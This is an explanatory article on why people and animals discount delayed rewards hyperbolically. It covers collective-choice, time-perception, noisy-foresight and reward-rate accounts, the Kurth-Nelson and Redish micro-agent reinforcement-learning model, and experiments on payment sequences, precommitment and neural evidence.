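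Jackson and Yariv prove that adding up satisfaction in this way, with any fixed weights, produces a present bias whenever people's discount factors differ. An even spread of discount factors gives hyperbolic discounting, as in the integral above. They also prove that any rule for combining preferences must be inconsistent over time if it respects unanimous agreement and doesn't just follow one person. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports laboratory experiments in which participants chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the participants showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

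Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that this proof of inconsistency assumes that the group judges future options the same way on every date. They show that a group can be consistent if each member's weight is multiplied by that member's discount factor each day. After one day Constantine would have 38% of the weight and Patience 62%, and the couple would still prefer to wait for the 15 units. Learning changes the weights of Sozou's chooser in the same way, multiplying the weight on each possible γ by γ for every day that the reward survives.

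However, the adjustment is hard to accept as a description of how the couple would decide, because Patience would have 99% of the say after ten days. Millner and Heal reply that this gives both partners' lifetime satisfaction equal weight, as each saw it on day 0, when Constantine cared very little about day 10. They think fixed weights are more plausible when a new group takes over the decision, as happens with successive generations.

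### Compressed time

Discounting could also look hyperbolic because people discount at a constant rate over perceived time. If a delay D feels as long as ln(1 + bD), exponential discounting at a rate a per unit of perceived time gives (1 + bD)^(−a). This is the general hyperbola described earlier, and it reduces to Mazur's formula when a = 1. *A neuroeconomic theory of rational addiction and nonlinear time-perception* (2011) bases the logarithm on the Weber–Fechner law, the psychological rule that a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

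Compressed time perception produces real preference reversals. With b = 0.1 per day, the ten days between day 20 and day 30 have a felt length of 0.29 when judged on day 0 and 0.69 when judged on day 20, so the same wait feels 2.4 times as long once it is about to start.

If people compress each interval from its own starting point, that could also explain why Read's participants discounted more over three eight-month intervals than over an undivided 24 months. With b = 0.1 per month and a = 1, a reward would keep 56% of its value over each eight-month interval, and so 17% over all three, compared with 29% over the undivided 24 months.

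Direct measurements of perceived time are suggestive but crude. *Hyperbolic Discounting* describes an experiment in which people marked how long a delay seemed on a 180 mm line running from "very short" to "very long". The average marks were at 106 mm for three months, 131 mm for a year and 140 mm for three years. Three years is twelve times as long as three months, yet its mark was only a third further along. But with three months at 106 mm, marking three years in proportion would require a line well over a metre long, so the length of the line forces some of the compression.

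*Functional Characterization of Choice-Implied Subjective Time in Intertemporal Financial Decisions* (2026) reports that discounting is closer to exponential when researchers calculate it on perceived time from measurements of this kind. But in *Quantifying the contribution of individual variation in timing to delay-discounting*, researchers measured how accurately each person judged intervals of seconds, then replaced the real delays in a discounting task with that person's estimates. This didn't significantly improve the match between each person's discounting over seconds and over days. People may therefore share a distorted sense of time that shapes the discount curve but doesn't explain why some are more impatient than others.

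### Noisy foresight

In *Myopia and Discounting*, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson describe a chooser who is perfectly patient but can't see the future clearly. The chooser imagines a future reward and gets a rough impression, s, of its true value, u. The impression is right on average, but its error has a variance of vD, which grows in proportion to the delay. The chooser also knows from experience how much rewards vary. In the simplest case, their values are normally distributed around zero with variance σ². The best estimate of u combines the two:

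estimate = s × σ² / (σ² + vD) = s / (1 + (v/σ²) × D)

Since s equals u on average, the average estimate is a hyperbola with k = v/σ². The chooser isn't discounting anything, only shrinking an unreliable impression towards what is typical, and the further away the reward is, the less reliable the impression. (If typical rewards are well above zero, the estimate shrinks towards that typical value instead, and an unusually small reward will look better from a distance.)

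Samuel Gershman and Rahul Bhui used this idea in 2020 to explain the magnitude effect. They proposed that people put more mental effort into imagining larger rewards. Greater effort reduces v and therefore k, and should also make choices more consistent. They found this link between consistency and the magnitude effect in two existing datasets and a new experiment.

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea ran a stronger test in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*. They gave people tasks that required much the same calculation as valuing a delayed payment but involved no delay, and the answers showed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern. In the ordinary delay tasks, the pattern was stronger among people whose choices were inconsistent or who were unsure of their answers, and it became stronger when the researchers made the problems more complicated.

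Nobody had to wait in the tasks without a delay, so impatience can't explain the hyperbolic curve there. For choices about money, at least, much of that shape may come from people's difficulty in working out how much of a sum is left after it shrinks repeatedly. That difficulty wouldn't explain why people put less weight on unpleasant work that is a week away, since Augenblick's students were dividing up tasks and had no sums of money to discount. It also seems unlikely to apply to pigeons and rats, which learn delays by waiting through them rather than by calculating.

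### Reward per unit of time

For animals that feed all day, waiting has a cost, because an animal that is waiting can't be eating something else. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, show how this can lead to a hyperbola. Suppose an animal picks the option with the most food per second, and even an "immediate" reward takes a short time m to collect. It is indifferent between a small reward r now and a large reward R after a delay d when

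r/m = R/(m + d), so r/R = m/(m + d) = 1/(1 + d/m)

This is Mazur's formula with k = 1/m. The rats with a k of about 0.08 per second would have an m of about 12 seconds.

Story and colleagues make a similar argument about investment. If a reward r taken now earns simple interest at a rate k, it grows to r(1 + kd) after a delay d. A chooser should then be indifferent between r now and r(1 + kd) after the delay, which again gives the hyperbola. Compound interest gives the exponential instead. Savers can usually reinvest their interest, so this is a weak reason for people to discount money hyperbolically.

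Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2014), in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, propose that animals maximise their reward rate over a limited window that includes the recent past. Suppose an animal has earned an average of a units of food per second over the last T seconds. Taking an immediate reward of size V would bring its rate to (aT + V)/T, and waiting t seconds for a reward r would bring it to (aT + r)/(T + t). Setting the two equal gives the immediate value of the delayed reward:

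V = (r − at) / (1 + t/T)

If recent earnings were zero, the formula is a hyperbola with k = 1/T. Otherwise the animal also subtracts the food it would normally have earned during the wait. This amount is the same for any reward, so it is a smaller fraction of a large one. With a = 0.1 and T = 100 seconds, a reward of 5 units after 20 seconds keeps 50% of its value, and a reward of 10 keeps 67%. The formula therefore produces a magnitude effect. It also produces a sign effect, since a loss of 5 units after 20 seconds counts as a loss of 5.8, so the animal should prefer to take the loss immediately.

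An animal that maximised its intake would count the whole trial, including any wait after the food. In many experiments, researchers add a pause after the smaller-sooner reward so that every trial lasts equally long. The larger-later option then always yields more food per minute. Suppose each trial lasts 60 seconds, and a rat can have one pellet at once or two pellets after three seconds. The second option gives twice as much food per minute. But if collecting the food takes two seconds and the rat ignores the pause after it, the options seem to yield 1/2 and 2/5 of a pellet per second, so the rat takes the single pellet.

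Tommy Blanchard and colleagues (2013) found evidence of this mistake in monkeys, which greatly underestimated the pauses after the reward. When the researchers made those pauses more noticeable, the monkeys chose the larger-later option more often. If the monkeys simply valued delayed food less, what happened after they ate wouldn't have changed their choices. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that these animal tasks may not measure discounting at all, or at least not what questionnaires measure in people. The argument doesn't extend easily to people deciding whether to wait 30 days for money, because they can earn and spend in the meantime.

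### Evidence that separates the explanations

Several of these explanations lead to the same formula, so we can't distinguish them from choices made on a single day. Later choices are more informative. All of these choosers will show a same-day reversal, but one who learns about a fixed risk will stick to the plan, while one with compressed time, or with weights that start afresh each day, will switch.

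In Halevy's later experiments with students, described in the previous section, a student who showed the first pattern would be time consistent but not stationary, and one who showed the second would be time invariant but not stationary. Neither group made up more than 13% of the students in either experiment. That figure is an upper limit for each pattern, because both groups can include people who were more patient about the near pair of payments than the far one.

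The wish for commitment also helps test these accounts. A chooser who has learned that a reward is safe has no reason to bind themselves in advance, since they expect to keep to the plan anyway. Gabaix and Laibson point out that their noisy forecaster wouldn't want commitment either, because the forecaster does switch but rightly regards the later judgement as better informed. Neither account, therefore, easily explains the pigeons and students in the previous section who chose to bind themselves, though few of the students would pay to do so.

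Some switching may come from patience that varies at random. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, model borrowers who draw a new discount factor each period and plan for every value they might draw. Their preferences are consistent over time. But if they overestimate their chances of being patient, they keep choosing earlier spending on worse terms, much as present-biased borrowers do. People like this would want flexibility rather than commitment.

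There is also direct evidence that people connect delay with risk. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, participants estimated how likely they were to receive a reward after various delays. Their estimates fell hyperbolically, as Sozou's theory predicts, and people whose estimates fell faster also discounted delayed rewards more steeply. Their delay discounting was not significantly related to how steeply they discounted rewards with stated odds. Story and colleagues reconcile the two results by noting that someone can be comfortable with known odds and still believe that delayed rewards tend not to arrive. The correlation between estimates and delay discounting doesn't show which came first, though, since people who dislike waiting may convince themselves that the later payment is unlikely to come.

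## How does the Kurth-Nelson and Redish learning model work?

An even spread of exponential discounters averages out to a hyperbola, but this doesn't explain how an animal learns what delayed food is worth. A rat, for example, has to learn the delay behind each lever by pressing it. In 2009, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish, then both neuroscientists at the University of Minnesota, modeled this learning with a population of exponential learners.

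### Learning from successive predictions

Kurth-Nelson and Redish started from temporal-difference learning, a method for learning the value of situations from the difference between successive predictions of reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it in the 1980s. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, it extends the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an earlier trial-by-trial theory of conditioning, to events in real time.

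The method divides experience into states, which are situations that the learner can tell apart, such as "the light is on" or "lever pressed, no food yet". Each state has a value, which is the total reward to expect from that point on, discounted for delay. The learner doesn't have to look far ahead to work this out, because the value of the next state already includes everything that comes after it. If a state lasts one time step, its value should be

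V(old) = γ × (R + V(new))

R is any reward that arrives as the state ends. V(old) is the value of the state that is ending, and V(new) is the value of the next state.

Before learning, the two sides of this equation disagree. The prediction error, δ, is the difference between them, and the learner corrects the old value by a fraction α of the error, called the learning rate:

δ = γ × (R + V(new)) − V(old)

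V(old) ← V(old) + α × δ

(Many versions, including the one in *A Competition of Critics in Human Decision-Making*, leave R undiscounted because they count the reward as immediate.)

Suppose a light comes on for one step, then a tone sounds for one step, and then food worth 10 arrives. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, with all values starting at zero. On the first trial, the light's value stays at zero because the tone has no value yet. The tone's prediction error is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its value rises to 0.9. On the second trial, the tone has some value, so the light's error is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and its value rises to 0.081. After many trials the tone is worth 9 and the light 8.1, and the errors disappear.

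Neuroscientists became interested in the method because midbrain dopamine neurons behave much like δ. They fire in a burst when food arrives unexpectedly. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts the food, the neurons fire in response to the light instead, and they pause if the food then doesn't arrive.

### Why the method suits exponential discounting

The learner in this example multiplies by the same γ at every step. The light is two steps from the food, so its value is 10 × 0.9 × 0.9, and a cue ten steps away would have a value of 10 × 0.9^10. The learner doesn't need a record of how far away the food is.

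A hyperbolic discounter needs to know how far away the reward is. With k = 1 per second, a reward of 10 that is one second away is worth 10/2 = 5, and a reward of 50 that is nine seconds away is worth 50/10 = 5. One second earlier, the reward of 10 was worth 10/3 = 3.33 and the reward of 50 was worth 50/11 = 4.55. A learner that has stored only the number 5 can't tell which of these values to give the preceding state. Fedus and colleagues note that researchers at first presumed, for this kind of reason, that temporal-difference learning couldn't handle hyperbolic discounting.

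One way round the problem is to let a state last longer than one step. The learner then applies the discount for the whole wait, d, at the moment it leaves the state. Kurth-Nelson (2012), in *Delay discounting as a tool for computational psychiatry*, writes the error for a hyperbolic learner of this type as

δ = (R + V(new))/(1 + kd) − V(old)

This works if the learner treats the entire wait as one state. With k = 1, food that comes after a ten-second state keeps 1/11 (9.1%) of its value, which matches the hyperbola.

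But suppose the rat can tell the ten seconds apart, perhaps because a light moves along a row. The wait is now a chain of ten one-second states, and the learner multiplies the food's value by 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 at each of them. After ten steps the food keeps 1/1024 of its value, or less than 0.1%, although the wait is no longer than before. The learner has become an exponential discounter with a γ of 0.5. A learner that always discounts exponentially multiplies the food's value by γ^10 whether it treats the wait as one step or ten.

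### The 2009 algorithm

Kurth-Nelson and Redish kept exponential discounting and replaced the single learner with a population of micro-agents. Their simulation has a world and an agent. The world is always in some state, which lasts for a number of time steps. The agent doesn't see this state directly and receives only an observation, such as two available levers, and sometimes a reward.

Each micro-agent has its own discount factor γ, drawn at random between 0 and 1, its own table of state values and its own prediction error. It also has its own belief about which state the world is in and how long the world has been there. In the simulations, all the micro-agents use the same map of the world, which lists the states, how long each one lasts and which states follow it.

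At each time step, every micro-agent compares the latest observation with its believed state. If the observation is impossible in that state, the micro-agent jumps to another state at random, with a higher probability for states that fit the observation. A micro-agent also changes its believed state when that state has lasted as long as the map allows, even if nothing in the world has changed.

Only the whole agent can act, and its micro-agents vote on what it does. At first it mostly explores, choosing among the actions allowed in the states its micro-agents believe they are in. The probability of exploring starts at 1 and falls by 5% with every reward, so it is close to zero after 200 rewarded trials, when Kurth-Nelson and Redish began to measure choices. When the agent isn't exploring, it adds up the micro-agents' estimates of R + V(new) for each available action and chooses each action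 with a probability proportional to its total. It then carries out the chosen action with a probability that depends on how many micro-agents believe they are in a state that allows it.

Learning happens whenever a micro-agent moves from one believed state to another. For micro-agent i, leaving a state after d time steps,

δᵢ = γᵢ^d × (R + Vᵢ(new)) − Vᵢ(old)

Vᵢ(old) ← Vᵢ(old) + α × δᵢ

These are the equations of ordinary temporal-difference learning, and nothing in them is hyperbolic. The average of all the prediction errors is not used in learning. Kurth-Nelson and Redish calculated it only to compare it with dopamine recordings.

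Suppose food worth 10 arrives five steps after a lever press. A micro-agent with a γ of 0.99 learns to value the press at 9.51, one with a γ of 0.9 at 5.90 and one with a γ of 0.5 at 0.31. With a learning rate of 0.1, each press moves a micro-agent's estimate a tenth of the remaining distance to its final value, so the estimate is about 90% of the way there after 22 presses. If the micro-agents' γs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of their final values is 10/(1 + 5) = 1.67, the same as under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1.

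The hyperbola depends on adding up the micro-agents' values instead of counting how many prefer each option. Suppose the choice is between 10 after one step and 50 after fifty steps. Only micro-agents with a γ above 0.968 prefer the 50, and they make up about 3% of the population. But they value the 50 so much more than the others do that they supply about 80% of its total value. The total for the 10 is about five times as large, so the agent takes the 50 about a sixth of the time. If the agent instead followed the majority, it would choose as its median micro-agent does, and would be an exponential discounter with a γ of 0.5. Kurth-Nelson and Redish say that the details of the voting rule aren't crucial, but this is true only of rules that preserve the average value.

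### What the beliefs are for

Kurth-Nelson and Redish say that the spread of beliefs and the spread of discount factors could each be right without the other. The spread of beliefs does little to explain discounting, but it helps to explain some findings about conditioning and dopamine.

In trace conditioning, a cue such as a light goes off before the food arrives, and animals take much longer to learn the connection than when the light stays on until then. The model represents the gap between cue and food as 10 or 50 identical-looking states. The micro-agents spread out among them, so each state receives only a fraction of every correction and gains value slowly. Learning was slower with 10 states than with one, and slower still with 50.

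The time between trials is also unmarked. In the simulations, the prediction error moved from the food to the cue within about 25 trials, then took thousands more to fade from the cue. Monkeys' dopamine neurons also stop responding to a cue eventually, but in one experiment this took about 30,000 movements. The model predicts that clear markers between trials would speed this up. However, the modeller chooses how many identical states to include, so the match to the animals' learning speed partly depends on that choice.

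### Shared values and separate values

Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared four versions of the agent to see which parts of the model solve the chain problem. For each version, the delay was either one long state or a chain of one-step states. The table gives the share of a reward's value that remains after ten steps under each version's discount curve.

| Version | One ten-step state | Ten one-step states |
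|---|---|---|
| One hyperbolic discount function | 1/11 | 1/1024 |
| One exponential discount factor | γ^10 | γ^10 |
| Many discount factors, shared values | 1/11 | 1/1024 |
| Many discount factors, separate values | 1/11 | 1/11 |

The model discounts hyperbolically in both cases only in the version where the micro-agents have different discount factors and separate value tables instead of a shared one.

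For example, suppose two micro-agents share a value, one with a γ of 0.9 and the other with a γ of 0.1, and a reward of 100 is coming. One step before the reward, they pull the shared value towards 90 and 10, so it settles at 50. One step earlier, they start from that 50 and pull towards 45 and 5, so it settles at 25. The shared value halves with each step further from the reward, and ten steps before the reward it is about 0.1.

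With separate tables, the micro-agents' values one step before the reward are 90 and 10, which also average 50. One step earlier, they are 81 and 1, which average 41, and ten steps before the reward the average is 17.4. The average falls more slowly than with a shared table, which stores only the 50 and not each micro-agent's value. With separate tables, the patient micro-agent keeps its value of 90, which shrinks by only a tenth with each further step back from the reward.

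With an even spread of γ and separate tables, the average keeps 1/2 of its value over the first step, 2/3 over the next, then 3/4, and so on up to 10/11 over the tenth. Multiplying these fractions gives 1/11, the share of the original value left after ten steps.

The micro-agents can share other things without harm. Fedus and colleagues later built a version for artificial agents that play Atari games, in which one deep neural network learns a single description of the game and uses it to estimate a separate value for each γ. They found that learning over many time horizons at once often improved on Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, even without hyperbolic discounting.

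Kurth-Nelson and Redish say that the micro-agent model with separate values best fits evidence that discounting stays hyperbolic across several delays, but that it is still an open question whether animals treat one long state and a chain of short ones alike. A test would have to change how the animal divides up the wait without changing its length. Kurth-Nelson and Redish also cite Read's experiments on subadditive discounting, in which people discount more over the parts of a wait than over the whole. A single hyperbolic learner would do the same, because it starts again at each part. The separate-values model can't produce this result, because its discounting depends only on the total delay. But Read's participants answered separate questions about each interval and never waited through them in sequence, so his experiments don't directly test how animals learn about a chain of states.

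### The simulated lever task

Kurth-Nelson and Redish also ran the model on a version of Mazur's adjusting-delay task, with a lever for each reward. They counted the agent as indifferent when it chose both levers equally often over 300 trials.

As with Mazur's pigeons, the slope of the line through the indifference delays shows how the agent discounts. Let A_S and A_L be the small and large rewards and D_S and D_L their delays. An exponential chooser is indifferent when A_S × γ^D_S = A_L × γ^D_L. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

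D_L = D_S + ln(A_L/A_S)/(−ln γ)

Plotted against D_S, this is a line with a slope of 1, whatever the rewards are. A hyperbolic chooser is indifferent when A_S/(1 + kD_S) = A_L/(1 + kD_L), which gives

D_L = (A_L/A_S) × D_S + (A_L/A_S − 1)/k

The slope is now the ratio of the large reward to the small one. If the large reward is twice the small one and k is 1, a hyperbolic chooser should be indifferent between the small reward after 5, 10 or 20 steps and the large one after 11, 21 or 41 steps, respectively. For the same delays to the small reward, an exponential chooser with a γ of 0.5 would be indifferent when the large one came after 6, 11 or 21 steps.

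The simulated agent's lines had slopes equal to the ratio of the rewards, and they started close to where the hyperbolic formula predicts. This shows that the averaging still works when the micro-agents have to learn their values by trial and error. The result isn't evidence that pigeons have many discount rates, because any learner with a hyperbolic discount curve would produce the same lines.

### Changing the mix of discount factors

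In another simulation, with 200 micro-agents and an even spread of γ, the curve 1/(1 + D) fitted the whole agent's discounting with an R² of 0.9999. Kurth-Nelson and Redish got qualitatively similar results with as few as ten micro-agents, though the discount curve was more reliable when the values of γ were evenly spaced instead of random.

An even spread always gives a k of 1 per time step, so the length of a step determines how impatient the agent is. If a step is one second, a one-second delay halves the value of food. The rats described earlier, with a k of about 0.08 per second, were much more patient. To match them with one-second steps, the population needs more patient micro-agents, half of them with a γ above 0.946.

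Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that the whole agent discounted more slowly when a larger share of its micro-agents were patient, and faster when a larger share were impatient. If the skew follows the weights in the previous section, the discounting stays hyperbolic and only k changes. A k of 0.5 requires half of the micro-agents to have a γ above 0.71, and a reward ten steps away then keeps 17% of its value. A k of 2 requires half to have a γ below 0.25, and the same reward keeps less than 5%.

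Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that smokers, problem gamblers and people who abuse drugs discount faster than other people because their micro-agents might include a larger share of impatient ones. The idea is plausible but hard to test with choices alone, because some mixture of discount factors can reproduce almost any steepness. If researchers could measure the mixture in another way, such as from brain activity, it would explain more about addiction than a higher k does.

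Like Mazur's formula, the model does not produce a magnitude effect, unless large rewards somehow engage more patient micro-agents. The simulations included only gains, so they don't show whether the model reproduces the slower discounting of losses.

### Choosing to remove a choice

Hyperbolic discounting gives an animal a reason to commit to a choice in advance, as Rachlin and Green's pigeons did. In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (2010), Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested whether their model would also precommit. They compared it with three other learning models that can discount hyperbolically.

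One of these is the single hyperbolic learner with long states. Another subtracts a fixed amount of value at each step and sets this amount from the average reward per step, so that the total loss over the wait matches a hyperbola. William Alexander and Joshua Brown devised the third, which tracks the average reward per trial, R. If the value at one step is V, the value one step earlier is VR/(V + R). *Discounting of reward sequences* later tested this model against the micro-agent model.

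Alexander and Brown's formula solves the problem of the stored 5, because R supplies the missing information about the delay. If R is 10, the next value is 50/15 = 3.33, and if R is 50, it is 250/55 = 4.55, both of which match the hyperbola. But this works only when there is one reward to track. An agent that sometimes takes the 10 and sometimes the 50 has an average reward in between, which gives the wrong value for both.

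In the test, the agent first chose between two paths. After 100 steps, one path led to a choice between a reward of 10 after one more step and a reward of 50 after 50 more steps. The other path led only to the reward of 50. With 1,000 micro-agents, the model preferred the smaller reward by 5.2 to 1 when it reached the choice, but at the start it preferred the path without the choice by 2.3 to 1. None of the other three learners ever committed itself to the larger reward in this way.

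An agent that learns one value per state can't precommit if it discounts both paths by the same rule. At the end of the 100 steps, the agent prefers the 10, so the free choice is worth more to it than the 50 alone. Discounting both values over the same 100 steps shrinks them but keeps them in the same order.

In the micro-agent model, the order of the two options can change. With a true hyperbola and k = 1, the free choice has an average value of 4.34 when the agent reaches it, compared with 0.98 for the 50 alone. But most of the 4.34 comes from impatient micro-agents, whose values almost vanish over the 100 steps between the start and the choice. At the start, the free choice is worth only 0.14, compared with 0.33 for the 50 alone. No individual micro-agent changes its preference, since each one that favours the 10 at the free choice also favours the path that leads there. The order changes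 because the most patient micro-agents dominate the vote when every reward is far away.

The micro-agents learn from what the whole agent actually does, so the value of the free choice already reflects that the agent usually takes the 10. The agent doesn't have to foresee this. In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) note that an animal could bind itself this way without consciously expecting to change its mind, which makes the account easier to apply to pigeons than Strotz's planner is.

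The model also bound itself more often when it had to decide further in advance, as the pigeons did. Steeper discounters were less likely than patient ones to bind themselves five steps ahead, but more likely to do so 100 steps ahead. Far from the rewards, a steep hyperbola is almost flat, so a steep discounter sees little difference between the two delays and chooses the larger reward. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest offering people with addictions, particularly those who discount steeply, ways to bind themselves as early as possible. Any agent that discounts hyperbolically across several choices should behave this way, so evidence for these predictions wouldn't favor the micro-agent model over other models of such agents.

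### Departures from a true hyperbola

One result in the 2010 simulations, the agent's preference for binding itself, does depend on the micro-agents. The preference disappeared when Kurth-Nelson and Redish reduced the number of micro-agents from 1,000 to 100. Raising the discount factor γ of the most patient micro-agent from 0.99 to 0.999 restored it.

The discount curves for 100 and 1,000 micro-agents are almost the same at short delays but differ at long ones. With an even spread of 100 values of γ, the average keeps 0.58% of a reward's value after 100 steps, compared with 0.94% for 1,000 values and 0.99% for the true hyperbola. At very long delays, only the most patient micro-agent has much value left, so the whole agent discounts exponentially at that micro-agent's rate. After 1,000 steps, 100 micro-agents keep about 2,000 times less value than the hyperbola. An R² of 0.9999 is a poor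 measure of the difference at long delays because it mostly reflects the early part of the curve, where the values are large.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish therefore predicted in 2009 that a large enough dataset would show departures from a hyperbola, since only an infinite number of exponentials can produce one exactly. They compared discounting with forgetting, which psychologists once described with a hyperbola. Experiments with very large datasets later found that a sum of exponentials describes forgetting better.

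This prediction is a fairly weak test of the model. Researchers already know that Mazur's formula fits imperfectly, and other formulas, such as constant sensitivity, depart from it without assuming micro-agents. The model also doesn't fix the number of micro-agents or the mix of γ values, so a curve that stayed hyperbolic over longer delays could mean that there are more micro-agents. A sum of exponentials with adjustable weights can fit many shapes.

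The model makes more specific predictions about the brain. If different dopamine neurons belong to different micro-agents, each neuron's response to a delayed reward should fall exponentially as the delay grows, at its own rate, even though the animal's choices are hyperbolic. Kurth-Nelson and Redish also make a prediction about tryptophan, a dietary precursor of serotonin that can change how steeply people discount. If tryptophan does this by changing which micro-agents take part in the vote, some of what a person learns with extra tryptophan would be stored in value tables that are inactive without it, and the person might have to relearn the task once the tryptophan wears off.

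## What evidence is there that people and animals use many discount rates at once?

The most direct evidence comes from mice, whose dopamine neurons respond to cues for delayed water as if each neuron had its own exponential discount rate. It is much less clear whether these different rates affect an animal's choices. Choices are weak evidence for many discount rates, because a single learner with the right rule can make the same choices as a population of micro-agents. To tell the two apart, researchers have had to look beyond the usual choice between a small reward and a large one.

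### Sequences of payments

The main rival to the micro-agents is Alexander and Brown's single learner from 2010, which the previous section introduced. Written for any k, and for rewards that arrive along the way, its rule is

V(old) = (R + V(new)) / (1 + k × V(new)/r)

R is any reward that arrives between the two states, and r is the total reward expected on the trial. The discount rate is proportional to V(new)/r, the share of value left, so it halves once half the value is gone. With a single reward, this produces a hyperbola.

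The rule gives a different result when there are several rewards. Suppose three payments of $1,000 are due in 10, 20 and 30 months, k is 0.1 per month and the steps are very short. Then r is the total, $3,000. After the second payment, only a third of r is still to come, so the learner discounts the last payment as slowly as a single reward that has already lost two-thirds of its value. At the time of the second payment, the third is therefore worth $750, rather than the $500 it would be worth on its own. The rule also raises the value of the earlier payments, though by less. The whole sequence is worth $1,237 today, compared with $1,083 if the payments are valued separately at $500, $333 and $250.

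Micro-agents can't raise the value of neighbouring rewards like this. Each one multiplies a reward by γ^D regardless of what else is coming, so its value for a sequence is the sum of the separate values. The same is true of the average across all the micro-agents.

Noah Zarr, Alexander and Brown tested this difference in *Discounting of reward sequences* (2014). They asked 25 people, nearly all students at Indiana University, to choose between money now and hypothetical money later. The later option was a single $1,000, a single $3,000, or three payments of $1,000 spaced one or five years apart, and the first payment came after one of seven delays between three months and seven years. For each of the 28 combinations of option and delay, they used 14 questions to estimate the person's indifference point. After each answer, the computer discarded only 60% of the range that the answer seemed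 to rule out, so a careless choice distorted the estimate less than in the usual adjusting-amount task.

Zarr and colleagues then fitted seven models to each person's answers. The table gives each model's value for the example above, assuming a single $1,000 payment in ten months is worth $500, and its average BIC (lower is better).

| Model | How it values the payments | Example | Average BIC | People it fitted best |
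|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with exponent | each one separately, by the Myerson-Green formula | varies | 321.87 | 5 |
| Mixed | back to the first payment, then the package back to today | $917 | 322.37 | 3 |
| Independent | each one separately, by Mazur's formula | $1,083 | 324.61 | 2 |
| Exponential | each one separately, at a constant rate | $875 | 325.85 | 7 |
| Recursive | Alexander and Brown's rule | $1,237 | 327.02 | 3 |
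| Recursive, with extra parameter | the same rule, with discounting that varies with amount | varies | 327.85 | 0 |
| Serial | each one back to the payment before it | $875 | 333.76 | 5 |

The independent model fitted significantly better than the recursive one (t = 3.90, p < 0.001). Two of the three researchers had devised the recursive model, so they had no obvious reason to favour the independent one. But the gap was only 2.4 BIC points, which makes a typical person's answers about three times as probable under the independent model, and the models missed people's indifference points by $272 on average. Zarr and colleagues simulated answers from each model to check that data this noisy could still separate the two, and the correct model fitted significantly better both times.

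Zarr and colleagues didn't run that check on the exponential model, which did surprisingly well. It was the best model for 7 of the 25 people, more than any other model, and its average fit did not differ significantly from that of the one-parameter independent model (t = −0.67, p = 0.51). They suggest that the hyperbolic models are so alike that the other 18 people were split among them. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that this group discounted hyperbolically.

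The experiment is consistent with the micro-agent model but gives it little specific support. The result counts against the recursive rule, but it fits any model that values payments separately equally well, including a single exponential discounter with one rate. Zarr and colleagues also didn't simulate micro-agents. They used Mazur's formula instead, because the mix of discount factors would have added parameters. Both theories also describe values learned from experience, whereas these participants read about payments up to 17 years away.

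Studies with real rewards mostly point the same way. Kris Kirby found in 2006 that the independent model predicted people's choices about real money. Suzanne Mitchell and Andrew Rosenthal found in 2003 that both the independent and mixed models described rats' choices well, although an earlier study of rats by Dani Brunner and John Gibbon had found that the mixed model did badly.

### Binding oneself, and a reply

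Kurth-Nelson and Redish had proposed a different test. In the simulations of *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, described in the previous section, only the micro-agents committed in advance to a reward of 50 after fifty steps, to avoid a later choice between that reward and a reward of 10 after one step. Pigeons also commit in advance, so this looked like good evidence that they use many discount rates.

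Zarr and colleagues replied that their learner can also commit with a small change to its rule. In the published rule, r is the total reward available on the trial. When they changed r to the reward still to come, they observed commitment in unpublished simulations.

Suppose k = 1 and the agent always takes the 10 when it has the choice. When it reaches the choice, the free option is worth 10/2 = 5 and the committed one 50/51, or about 0.98. But r is 10 on the free path and 50 on the committed path, so value shrinks faster on the free path. A hundred steps earlier, the free option is worth 10/102, or about 0.10, and the committed one 50/151, or about 0.33, so the agent commits.

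The adjusted learner stores two numbers for each state, the value and the reward still to come, which together give the delay. Commitment is therefore evidence against learners that store a single number per state and shrink all of them by one rule. The extra information an animal needs could be a set of values at different discount rates, but it doesn't have to be. The adjusted rule would also come closer to the independent model on sequences, valuing the three payments at $1,147 instead of $1,237, so the 2014 experiment is a weaker test of it than of the original.

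Kurth-Nelson and Redish report that their model also reproduces what Ainslie called bundling: people choose more patiently when one decision settles many. A chooser with k = 0.1 prefers $60 now to $100 in ten days. If the same choice comes up every 20 days and the chooser must decide the first four together, the four $60 payments are worth $101 today and the four $100 payments $104, so it's better to wait every time. An exponential discounter would never switch, because bundling multiplies the values of both options by the same factor. But any hyperbolic curve produces bundling, as it does commitment, if the values of the separate payments add up.

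*Don't Let Me Do That!* makes a prediction that goes beyond hyperbolic discounting in general. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compare two real people whose choices gave nearly the same k but whose discount curves had slightly different shapes. They predict how each would handle a choice, six days away, between $100 at once and $150 a day later. One should mildly prefer the $100 when the time comes and refuse to commit to the $150 beforehand, while the other should strongly prefer the $100 when the time comes but still commit to the $150 beforehand. This would be a good experiment, but it tests how much the exact shape of the curve matters, and many rates are only one way of getting an unusual shape.

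They also concede that the many rates need not belong to one learning system. A habit system could contain all of them, as the micro-agent model assumes. Alternatively, a patient planning system might control choices while both rewards are far off, and a more impulsive system might take over when the small reward is within reach, which would require only two or three rates. Choices can hardly distinguish these possibilities, so brain recordings matter more.

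### Maps of fast and slow discounting

Early neural evidence came from Saori Tanaka and colleagues (2004), who scanned people's brains and looked at the striatum, a deep structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine. Activity in its lower front part followed predictions of immediate reward, and activity in its upper rear part followed predictions of reward further in the future. Kurth-Nelson and Redish cite this gradient in support of their model.

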